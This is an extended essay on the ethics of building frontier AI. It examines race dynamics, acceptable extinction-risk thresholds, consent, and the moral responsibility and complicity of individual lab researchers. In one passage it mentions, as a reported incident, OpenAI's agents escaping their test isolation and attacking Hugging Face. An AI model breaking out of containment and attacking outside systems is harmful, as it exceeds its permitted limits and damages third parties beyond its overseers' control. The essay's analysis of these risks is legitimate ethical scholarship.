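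Tests help only if they can tell an acceptable system from a dangerous one. In one of Bostrom's models, a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk of catastrophe. The chance of passing five independent tests in a row is then 59% for a system with a 10% risk, 33% for one with a 20% risk, and about 1 in 3,000 for one with an 80% risk. Such tests would catch a terrible system but could easily miss the difference between a 10% and a 20% risk, which amounts to 800 million lives on average. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

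Even when releasing an AI system is the only way to learn about some of its effects, the release may not be worth the danger. Drug companies can discover some side effects only by giving a drug to people, but they start with a few people who have agreed to take it, and regulators can stop the trial.

### If a worse company would get there first

The history of the labs shows how persuasive the third premise can be. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit all humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new lab was supposed to protect the world from a less trustworthy one, but it also added a competitor, and at most one of the four can be right to consider itself the safest.

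If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* gives reasons to doubt that reckless companies will be incompetent and fall behind on their own. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers had played down a flaw they knew about. Both companies are still giants. In July 2025 xAI won a contract from the American defence department around the time its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler. Worse rivals do exist, so that part of the premise is correct.

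A careful lab doesn't necessarily make the world safer by racing. Suppose its own system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and a rival's carries 15%. If the careful lab stays out, the world faces a 15% risk. If it goes first and the rival launches anyway, the world faces both risks, or 23.5% in total. Going first reduces the danger only if it is at least 63% likely to stop the rival's system from doing harm, by preventing its launch or providing a defence against it.

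Past releases have not stopped rivals, who matched each leading model within months, and each model's success attracted more money to the field. A careful lab could answer that the last step, building superintelligence, will be different because the first such system could protect the world against later ones. It could also answer that a lab at the front can improve everyone's safety methods. The first answer requires that the lab's own system be under control. The second requires less, and Anthropic's influence on other labs' safety frameworks gives it some support. Neither answer shows that the lab has to release models as fast as it does.

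If Anyone Builds It argues that a company which feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to end the race. That is a fair test of sincerity. Amodei has come part of the way since September 2026 by asking for laws that would slow every lab, though he wants the race to continue at a safer pace. A company that used the third premise while lobbying against common limits would fail the test, because it would be helping to keep the premise true. (An employee who says that someone else would do her job is making a different claim, about the effect of one person.)

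### The argument from China

Governments hear the same argument about countries. At Harvard in November 2024, Schmidt said that a lead of even a few months could bring "a very, very profound advantage", and that the United States was falling behind China. Six months earlier, he had said it was two or three years ahead. A lead of that size seldom disappears in six months, so at least one of his estimates was probably wrong.

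One of the two fears in the argument is that China would lose control of its AI. Häggström replies that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more willing than American leaders to destroy the world. A system that escapes is equally dangerous whoever built it, so this fear is at least as good a reason to seek an agreement as to race. As in the build-or-pause game, whether both governments would prefer to stop together depends on how bad each thinks a disaster would be.

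The other fear is that China would keep control of its AI and use it to dominate everyone else. This fear is harder to answer, because a safe and obedient AI would make an authoritarian state stronger. But we have to weigh it against the danger that racing adds. Suppose racing raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Someone who considers such domination a tenth as bad as extinction should accept the race only if it lowers the chance of domination by more than ten points. People in Brazil or India would bear the same risk of extinction as Americans but gain less from an American victory, so they might weigh these risks differently.

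Bostrom lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. Development could move to less cooperative countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause and produce a sudden jump in capabilities when it ended. A pause might also become permanent, which he thinks would leave billions of people to die of old age. These are good objections to some kinds of pause, but they apply least to a leader that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. If two countries are level, Bostrom thinks they might still agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

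The argument from China justifies, at most, going fast enough to stay ahead. A country with a six-month lead could spend five months on safety and still be first. People who use the argument to oppose any slowdown need to explain why a smaller lead would not be enough.

### How much risk is tolerable

Häggström's example of a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing his passengers, challenges the fourth premise. But some differences between the driver and a lab make the lab's risk easier to justify. The family in the taxi is healthy, and the bridge will come down in five minutes. If a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal, 1% might be a reasonable risk. A second taxi full of other people, about to jump the same gap with a drunk driver, would also complicate the case, but only if the first driver's jump helped stop it.

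Old and sick people resemble Bostrom's patient, while healthy children resemble Häggström's family. For nearly everyone, though, waiting a year is much more like waiting for a bridge than permanently refusing an operation.

Zero risk is an impossible standard. Häggström points out that crossing a street might conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a world war. He would not object to a release with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A release with a one-in-a-million chance would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses can lead to absurd conclusions, but the risks lab leaders talk about are not tiny.

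In his February 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the largest risk of existential catastrophe a person would accept from AI. The name refers to the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. Aaronson put his own parameter at 2%. According to Häggström, his reason is that AI might save humanity from the many other things that could wipe it out. Aaronson was then a visiting scientist at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety (Filan, 2023).

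Aaronson's 2% covers the whole development of AI. Häggström warns against allowing 2% for each release, because the risks add up. If every release carries a 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98 to the power *n*. After 10 releases it is 82%, and after 35 it is about 49%, so extinction is more likely than survival. Four or more labs each release several models a year, so 35 releases don't take long. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700.

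This calculation assumes that each release brings a new 2% risk even if all the earlier ones went well. The total would be lower if the releases shared a single danger. For example, if there were a 2% chance that the usual training method had a fatal flaw, and the flaw would appear in the first model, the other 34 releases would add no risk. The truth is probably between these cases, because some dangers recur in every model and a stronger model can turn a harmless flaw into a deadly one.

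Other dangerous industries work with much lower limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000 years. American and European aviation authorities accept a failure that would destroy an airliner only if its probability is at most about one in a billion per flight hour. They apply this limit to each kind of failure separately and assume that an aircraft may have about a hundred kinds, so the total is about one in ten million per flight hour. At that rate, a passenger would have to fly nonstop for 23 years to face a 2% risk of death.

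The risks that these limits allow also add up. With about 440 reactors in the world, the nuclear benchmark would allow one damaged core roughly every 23 years. Societies tolerate this rate because they survive such accidents, and often nobody dies. An extinction risk should be far lower than the risk of a damaged core, but many AI researchers estimate that the risk from AI is far higher.

A defender of the labs can reply that AI might cure ageing, which no nuclear reactor could do, and that a larger benefit justifies a larger risk. They can add that early aviation was much more dangerous than today's, and that flying became safe because people kept doing it. Bostrom's case rests entirely on the first argument, which is a serious one. The aviation argument is weaker, because early pilots mostly risked their own lives, and after each crash other people were still alive to improve the next aircraft.

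Nuclear and aviation companies also have to show that they meet the limit before they may operate. Häggström wants the same burden of proof for AI. No lab could meet it today for a strict limit, since nobody knows how to show that a frontier model's risk of catastrophe is as low as one in a million, or even one in a hundred. It would be strange to let a company impose more risk because it can't measure that risk, though someone who favours deployment may call the demand impossible.

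### The precedent of 1945

The physicists of the Manhattan Project faced a similar decision, because they worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Three of them, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, examined the question and found such a fire very unlikely. They ended their report by admitting that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". The report that Häggström quotes is dated 1946, so these doubts remained after the project had gone ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945.

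Häggström sees the same pattern in the Trinity nuclear test and OpenAI's release of GPT-4, which also followed a report calling for further research on a danger it could not rule out. In both cases a small group took a risk on behalf of everyone, and nothing terrible happened. We now know the Trinity test could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people in charge did not know it then, so the good outcome does not show that their decision was right.

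The differences mostly make the risk from AI harder to justify. The physicists had one well-defined question and a theory that let them calculate an answer, even if the theory might have been wrong. AI developers have nothing comparable for loss of control. Arthur Compton's limit of about three in a million was roughly 30,000 times lower than a 10% risk. The Trinity test also showed that a bomb of that kind would not ignite the air, while the safe release of one AI model is much weaker evidence that a stronger successor will be safe.

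The labs are easier to defend than the Manhattan Project in that they are making something people want to use, whereas the Project was a secret weapons programme. They have also discussed the danger in public, which gives others a chance to object. They are harder to defend in that they are private companies with shareholders, while a government at war ran the Manhattan Project.

The Manhattan Project is also a warning about the third premise. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first bomb test, and nearly all of them carried on. By then they had other reasons to continue, including the project's momentum and the war with Japan. People can start a race because they sincerely fear a worse rival, then finish it for largely different reasons.

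### Who has agreed to the gamble

If all four premises were true, they would show that the gamble is a good one, but not that a company may take it for everybody else. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is right that the operation is worth the risk. Bostrom's comparison with surgery therefore raises the question of consent, which, as Häggström complains, Bostrom's paper never discusses.

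Medicine's rule of informed consent doesn't transfer easily to large projects. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006, in an article that Häggström cites, that informed consent requires each person to have the right to opt out. If everyone affected by a large project could veto it, one objector could stop any dam, airport or vaccine factory, and much of the progress that has made people richer would have been impossible. If some people can't opt out, whatever permission the project has shouldn't be called informed consent. So the lack of individual consent can't be a sufficient objection to AI, because the same objection would apply to nearly every large project.

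Häggström asks for collective consent instead. He first described this as democratic elections in which the campaigns centre on AI risk and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. No technology has ever met that standard. A more modest version already exists for aircraft and reactors, where citizens elect legislatures that set up regulators with the power to refuse a licence. American law gives no agency a comparable power over frontier models.

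Defenders of the labs could say that elected governments have heard the warnings and chosen to let development continue. That gives the labs some support, particularly in the United States, where the president has openly rejected a slowdown. But few voters chose their representatives on this issue, and most of the people at risk can't vote in the United States. Buying a ChatGPT subscription isn't consent to the risk either, since the buyer is only agreeing to use a product and can't accept a risk on her neighbours' behalf.

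Even an informed majority vote would not fully settle whether imposing the risk is fair. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should want AI sooner than people who are young and comfortable. Delay could deprive a dying person of her only chance to survive, while moving fast could shorten a child's life by seventy years. Children have the most years to lose, but they can't vote. Fair collective consent would need some protection for the people who lose out, as well as a vote.

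Opinion polls are the closest we have to evidence of what people want. Häggström cites reports on American opinion in 2023 and British opinion in 2025, and concludes that at least in the West a silent majority supports slowing the race to superintelligence. If so, the labs can't claim that the public supports them. The polls cover only a few countries, though, and agreeing with a pollster requires no sacrifice. A person may want companies to slow down and still use their products every day, or care too little about the subject to change her vote.

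Polls also rarely ask people to weigh one loss against another. A poll might ask whether companies should slow down without mentioning what people could lose from a delay, or whether people want AI to cure cancer without mentioning the danger. It would be more useful to ask how many years people would wait for such cures if waiting cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%. Bostrom notes that stated preferences can differ from what is good for people, and he might expect many respondents to misjudge their own interests. Häggström calls it paternalism to impose a risk on those grounds. Surgeons, similarly, have to ask for patients' consent even though patients can misjudge operations.

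## When an individual researcher is responsible

A lab can endanger people without their consent only because individual employees train the model, test it, run its computers and approve its release. If a release is too dangerous to justify, some of them may share the blame. How much blame each deserves depends on what they did, what they knew and how freely they acted. It also depends on which sense of "responsible" is meant.

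### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone is causally responsible for an outcome if her actions helped bring it about. A nurse who gives a patient a drug from a mislabelled bottle may cause his death, but she has done nothing wrong.

Blame requires more than a causal link. *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room?* describes a philosophical tradition, associated with P. F. Strawson, that ties responsibility to reactions such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. If a patient dies because someone carelessly put the wrong label on a bottle, that person is responsible in this sense because the family can reasonably resent what he did.

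Legal liability determines who has to pay or face punishment. It often differs from blame, because an employer usually pays for harm that employees cause through their work. A researcher could therefore deserve blame for a disaster without owing anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people who focus only on compensation overlook other useful parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for one's decisions.

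A person can also be responsible for preventing future harm. A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers before any of them is in trouble, and she has a duty to help them even if she did nothing to endanger them. Similarly, a researcher who finds a dangerous fault that a colleague left in a model may have a duty to act on it.

### Whether a researcher meets the conditions for blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually blame someone only if her actions helped cause the outcome, she could have known what might happen, and she acted freely. There must also have been a wrong for her to contribute to.

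Almost everyone who works on a frontier model meets that condition in a weak sense, because they contribute to the model's effects. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) distinguishes being one of many causes from being a cause worth singling out. Which causes we single out depends partly on what we can expect of someone in that position. An oil executive who neglected his duties can be one of the most important causes of a spill, even if he contributed less to it than the workers on the rig. Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. For example, perhaps no single person would have caused "the AI disaster of 2028", but one manager may have cancelled the last round of tests.

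According to Thompson, a researcher can be responsible for a failure she didn't foresee exactly if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because her employer rewarded people for finishing quickly. After the public warnings and the incidents of 2026, few people at the frontier labs can claim they had never heard of the danger. Some may sincerely believe that it is tiny. That belief can excuse them if they examined the evidence fairly, but not if they avoided looking. Others may know about the danger in general but not about a bad test result that their managers kept from them before a release. They deserve less blame for that release than the managers do.

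Most researchers cannot stop a release, but they control their own work and may be able to ask for another test, object in writing or move to a different project. Thompson points out that officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their options. He borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw his cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain still chooses, and we should judge him by the options he had. An employee who would have to leave the country if she lost her job has fewer realistic options than a famous scientist whom rivals want to hire, so she deserves less blame for the same work.

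If the release was justified, the people who worked on it didn't contribute to a wrong. But an individual can still do wrong during a justified release, for example by falsifying a test that the model would have passed anyway.

### Recklessness, negligence and public warnings

Criminal law distinguishes recklessness from negligence. Under the American Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, a reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. A builder who throws bricks off a roof is reckless if he sees people below and negligent if he never looks down, and most people blame him more in the first case.

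This creates a problem for lab leaders who warn about AI. An executive who has publicly put the chance of disaster at 25% can't later say she didn't know, while a rival who never mentioned the danger might claim he was only negligent. It would be perverse if leaders could avoid blame by keeping quiet.

But a warning is only evidence of what the speaker knew. An executive who privately holds the same 25% estimate and hides it is at least as reckless, and she also prevents others from protecting themselves. An executive who warns the public fulfils part of her duty, because governments can then act.

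Warning people about the dangers of her work doesn't give a researcher permission to continue it. A builder who shouts before throwing bricks helps the people below if they can move away, but nobody can move away from a catastrophe that affects the whole planet. Her warnings also prove that she knows about the risk, so to avoid the charge of recklessness, she has to show that the risk is justifiable. Lab leaders who believe that their work makes the world safer are relying on this defence.

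Blaming only those who know about a danger would also give people a reason not to find out. Thompson therefore accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. If an executive cancels a test because she fears the result, not knowing what it would have shown should do little to excuse her.

### The problem of many hands

Even when the conditions for blame are clear, it may be hard to find anyone who meets them for an entire disaster. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

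In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the same problem in computing, along with three other barriers to accountability. She revisited all four with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022). Developers may excuse errors as unavoidable "bugs", people may blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and the industry may own software without being liable for it. Frontier AI makes it particularly tempting to blame the computer. People at OpenAI gave the agents the test and built the isolation that failed, yet it is natural to say that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

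Spreading responsibility over many people doesn't necessarily make each person's part small. Suppose a lab's 5,000 employees jointly create a 1% chance of killing eight billion people. The expected loss is 80 million lives, or 16,000 for each employee if we divide it equally. Equal shares are unrealistic, but the example shows why "I am only one of thousands" is a weak excuse when the possible harm is this large.

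One answer to the problem is shared responsibility, where each person answers for her own part. Thompson thinks this works better than most people assume, but he admits that the individual mistakes may turn out to be minor compared with the damage. The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a forward-looking version for injustices that arise from a whole social structure. As *A bio-psycho-socio-planetary model of health and Iris Marion Young’s concept of responsibility* explains, the harm in such cases is often unintended and can't be traced directly from one person to another. Young thought the people whose actions sustain the structure should work together to change it. For AI, these people would include investors and customers as well as researchers.

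Another answer is to hold the group itself responsible. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* discusses the view that a group can be responsible when its members share an intention, meaning that their individual plans depend on one another. Lab staff building a model together fit this description well. Rival labs don't, because each is trying to beat the others. Collective responsibility may therefore cover what one lab does, but it doesn't easily cover the race between labs, which causes much of the danger.

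Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation, because that either makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. He prefers to attach responsibility to roles. Someone should have the job of finding and correcting flaws in how the organisation works, so that if she neglects it, everyone knows whom to blame. She must be independent enough to criticise the organisation and know it well enough to see what is wrong. These requirements conflict, because the people with the best inside knowledge often depend on the organisation or have friends there. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let in embedded evaluators, who face the same difficulty.

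Investigators can make the problem worse by not naming individuals. The 9/11 Commission chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later said that criticism of Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, would have dominated the news coverage and split the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks the report was less useful as a result. A lab that investigates its own accident has similar reasons to blame "the process" rather than specific people.

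### Whom experts hold responsible

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). This was a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

Developers of general-purpose AI received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received the same for most risks. Members of the public mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and the users of AI the most vulnerable. People in danger are often not the ones responsible for their safety. Airline passengers, for example, depend on aircraft manufacturers. But aviation regulators enforce strict standards, so manufacturers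 can't ignore their responsibility as easily as AI developers can.

These ratings concern a duty to act, not blame for past harm. They also combine three questions: who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. A rating of 5 could therefore mean different things to different experts. The experts rated kinds of organisation, so their answers don't settle how a lab's chief executive and its engineers should divide the responsibility. The study warns of an "accountability sink", where many parties share a responsibility and none of them acts on it. Developers and governments could easily create one, since each can wait for the other to act.

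*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the experts' ratings with what large companies say in public. It covers 539 documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Companies were no more likely to mention a risk if the experts held their kind of company responsible for it.

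The 100 largest companies included 13 developers of general-purpose AI. Eleven of them acknowledged that AI might discriminate against people, but only two acknowledged misalignment. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the danger of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Companies mentioned a risk more often when experts judged their sector more vulnerable to it. This is consistent with companies reporting dangers to themselves more readily than dangers to other people.

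The sample included only companies with publicly traded shares at the end of 2025, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have discussed catastrophic risk at length, so we can infer little about them from the results. A company that leaves a risk out of its documents may also be working on it privately. Still, ignoring a danger and knowingly continuing despite it call for different responses, because a large developer that never considers misalignment may be negligent, while a lab that describes the danger in detail and continues anyway has to answer a charge of recklessness.

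### Complicity

Most employees don't decide whether to release a model, so if the release is wrong, someone else is mainly responsible. Complicity is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong committed mainly by others. A complicit researcher can be partly to blame for a wrong she neither planned nor could have prevented.

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz begins with the common assumptions that a person is accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could control whether it happened (*Christopher Kutz on Complicity*). But when a large group does terrible harm, every member may be able to say truthfully that they made no difference and couldn't control whether it happened. In his dissertation, *Complicity* (1996), Kutz argues that our usual way of assigning responsibility overlooks such distant or marginal contributors.

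Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they intentionally take part in, whether or not their own part makes a difference. His best-known example is the bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had not flown, but each joined in burning it. *Complicity* (Kutz 2000) opens with several cases, including one of helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a dangerous fuel system. A researcher at a lab that knowingly releases an unsafe model is in much the same position as that designer.

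Kutz's principle depends on participation, so it may miss people who help from outside. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, accepts the principle as a starting point but argues for expanding it.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin instead define complicity as a secondary contribution that causes, or could cause, someone else's wrong. People who plan and carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is fully responsible for it, while people whose involvement has no causal effect are less than complicit. Contributors can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's aims. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* explains that it is enough that they contribute willingly and know, or are at fault for not knowing, that they are contributing and that something is wrong with the project.

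Lepora and Goodin then grade complicity. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives their formula, which in words is:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

"Responsibility" here combines how freely a person acted with how much she knew. "Badness" is how serious the main wrong is. "Contribution" depends on how central her part was, how close it was to the harm, whether anyone could reverse it and whether she helped with the planning. Someone who smuggles a rifle to an assassin makes an essential contribution. A backup sniper who never fires makes a potentially essential one, because the first sniper might have missed.

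The blame people deserve for a harm scales with how responsible they are for it, so someone with no responsibility deserves no blame, whatever the other factors. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is in this position. An engineer who helps build an oppressive system because her employer threatens to fire her deserves some blame, but less than if she had chosen freely, since losing a job is bad but much less coercive than a gun.

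The formula shows which factors matter, but it can't measure blame precisely. The part about shared purpose doesn't depend on how bad the wrongdoing is, so, oddly, a person who fully shares a petty thief's purpose gets as much blame from that part as one who fully shares a murderer's.

For AI, it is also unclear which purpose counts. Nobody at the labs wants a catastrophe. If a release is wrong, it is wrong because it exposes people to too much danger, so the relevant purpose is to release the model despite that danger.

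### Five people and one release

If a lab releases a model that is too dangerous to justify, the wrong is equally grave for everyone involved, but the other factors differ from person to person.

| Person | Contribution | Knowledge of the danger | Shares the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Makes the decision | High | Yes, and sets it |
| Pretraining researcher | Central, but far from the release | Usually high | Often |
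| Safety researcher | May be what makes the release possible | Highest | Partly or not at all |
| Computing engineer | Necessary, but general | Varies | Varies |
| Academic who published a method | Early and irreversible | Low for this release | No |

The chief executive makes the decision to release, so she is more than complicit. Even if competition left her only bad options, she still chose among them, like Aristotle's captain, and she had more options than anyone else at the company. Directors who approved the plan when they could have stopped her may be just as responsible.

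A pretraining researcher makes the model powerful, which is central to both its value and its danger. Others decide what to do with the model, which puts some distance between her and the release. But if she knows that the lab intends to release whatever she produces, that distance doesn't excuse much. She is seriously complicit if she also wants the lab to win the race and resents delays.

A safety researcher may contribute as much as a pretraining researcher. The best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the lab trains it to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed it for language models and other systems partly as safety work, and it later helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough to sell. The two researchers differ in shared purpose. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, suppose the wrong scores 1 for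 badness and both researchers score 0.8 for responsibility and 0.5 for contribution. If the pretraining researcher scores 0.5 for shared purpose and the safety researcher 0.1, their totals are 0.8 and 0.48.

The safety researcher may also be choosing the lesser evil. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers who have to give supplies to a warlord to feed starving people. They think these workers may be right to do it, but should admit that they are contributing to something bad. The same applies to a safety researcher whose work makes models safer but also helps the lab sell them sooner. In Gan's model, extra safety research led labs to race harder but still reduced the total danger. If that is true in reality, her work is probably worth doing. The excuse fails if she approves a safety report she believes is misleading, because she is then helping the lab release the model despite the danger.

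The two theories differ on the engineer who runs the computing clusters. Her machines support everything the lab does, including safety tests and medical research, so her contribution to this release is fairly small by Lepora and Goodin's grading. Kutz would hold her accountable for the release, even if her work made no difference to it, because she deliberately takes part in the lab's joint project. Kutz's answer seems too harsh if she took the job to maintain computers and knows little about the models. It is more convincing if she spent the month before the launch making sure the training run finished on time.

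The academic takes no part in the lab's project, so she isn't complicit in Kutz's sense. She may still have contributed more than any employee, since every lab can use a published method and she can't withdraw it. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* similarly treats a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to later harm who may not deserve blame. Whether she deserves blame depends largely on what she could foresee. A general improvement in training has thousands of uses, and it would be unreasonable to blame her for the worst of them. But misuse is easy to predict if she publishes a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards before developers have had a chance to respond.

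### If the gamble comes off

If the dangerous model in the example carried a 1% risk of disaster, nothing terrible would happen 99 times out of 100. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this kind of case "moral luck". Two people drive home equally drunk, and one kills a child who runs into the road. We blame that driver much more, and the law punishes him more severely, although both drivers made the same choice and differed only in their luck.

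Some philosophers conclude that the two drivers are equally to blame, because nobody should be judged by things outside her control. Others accept that results matter. But judging by results would be useless for extinction, because nobody would be left to blame anyone if it happened, and there would be no disaster to blame anyone for if it didn't. So if anyone can be to blame for risking extinction, it has to be for taking the risk.

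It is less obvious who has a complaint when nothing happens. If a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires it at his sleeping neighbour, but the chamber is empty and she never finds out, it is hard to say how her life went any worse. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein has argued that exposure to risk is itself a harm, which would mean that he harmed her. But if a risk were always a harm, every careful driver would also harm the pedestrians she passed.

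A simpler answer is that people can be wronged without being harmed. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs her, even if she never suffers for it. The man with the revolver wrongs his neighbour because he treats her life as something he may gamble with. A careful driver doesn't wrong pedestrians, because the risk she imposes is tiny, everyone gains from a system that allows driving, and pedestrians may impose similar risks when they drive. A lab that makes an unjustifiably dangerous release immediately wrongs everyone it endangers, whatever happens later. It also harms people who live in fear of the danger.

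As with the Trinity test, the outcome of a decision doesn't show whether it was right. If people took a tiny risk that was well worth taking and disaster followed, they would have caused it without being to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver has done nothing wrong, but he will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't.

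### Professional duties

Some professions set out their members' duties in advance. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, commits members to avoiding harm and putting the public good at the centre of their work. Under its 2018 version, members should also take extraordinary care with machine learning. If a system's future risks are unpredictable, they should reassess them often or not deploy it, a test few frontier models would pass easily.

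The ACM can expel a member who breaks its code of ethics, but nobody needs to be a member to build AI. Licensed engineers in the United States face a heavier penalty, because state boards can take away their licences for breaking the boards' rules of conduct. Those rules are similar to the ones set by the National Society of Professional Engineers, which requires its members to hold public safety "paramount" and to notify the appropriate authority if someone overrules them in a way that endangers life.

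Licensing also helps with the problem of many hands. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the hanging rods during construction had doubled the load on a critical joint, and the engineers and the steel company disagreed about who should have checked the joint. But an engineer had accepted responsibility for the design by putting his seal on the drawings. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers.

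A similar seal for AI models would be harder to use. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a joint and compare it with an accepted standard, but nobody can do the same for a model's risk of catastrophe. Engineering licences are also less common than the comparison suggests. Many American engineers who design products for a manufacturer don't need one, and in 2019 the body that sets the national exams dropped its software engineering exam because so few people took it.

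*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code that would require AI safety researchers to be open about their work, have others look for flaws in their results, and review how uncertain they are. The field could adopt these rules without waiting for a way to measure catastrophic risk. They would make safety claims more trustworthy, but they wouldn't stop a company from ignoring an honest report.

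A lab could still borrow one useful feature of the engineer's seal by naming, before each release, one person who must approve the safety report and may refuse. She would certify that the lab ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, not that the model is harmless. She could check both, and if the report proved misleading, she could not say that checking it was someone else's job.

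## The argument that someone else would do the work

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. He gave the same excuse to Ben Lazarus of The Spectator, but added that he had no real regrets, because until very recently AI had seemed likely to bring great benefits.

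The excuse fits Hinton worse than almost anyone. He kept working on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, for decades while most AI researchers thought they were a dead end. Somebody else might have got there much later. The excuse is more plausible for one of the many people who now apply to work at frontier labs. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. If I refuse the job, someone equally able will take it.
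2. The outcome will therefore be the same.
3. My refusal will therefore achieve nothing.
4. It is therefore not wrong for me to take the job.

Companies argue in much the same way about their rivals, but a whole lab is far harder to replace than one of its engineers.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams devised the best-known test of this argument in 1973. The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells his story. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if George refuses, the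 job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will push the research along faster.

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. George's case for accepting is even stronger than the numbered argument, because his replacement would do more harm than he would.

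Williams thought this answer came far too easily. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) describes two complaints. One is that consequentialists hold people responsible for too much, including what other people do. If George refuses and his rival develops a deadlier gas, a consequentialist holds George responsible for the gas. Williams called this "negative responsibility".

The other complaint concerns George's integrity. Opposing chemical weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around, and a consequentialist expects him to drop it as soon as somebody else's plans mean that keeping it would lead to a worse outcome. Williams thought that a person who lived like this would hardly have commitments of his own.

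Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs other considerations. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain offers to free the rest if Jim shoots one of them. Williams supposed that Jim should probably accept, but he objected to treating this as obvious.

George also has a better excuse than most AI researchers. His children are suffering and he has no other job offer, whereas a researcher whom several companies want to hire can turn one down without hardship.

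### How hard a researcher is to replace

If the next applicant were just as good, labs would have no reason to pay a fortune for a particular person. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that only a few senior people got offers that large. That summer the New York Times reported that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Ordinary pay is lower, but *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still puts OpenAI researchers' salaries at six to seven figures.

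*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2023 and substantially revised in August 2024, challenges the replaceability argument by arguing that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a shortage of talent. It adds that a job offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the runner-up. If the work is harmful, you would then do more harm than the runner-up would have done.

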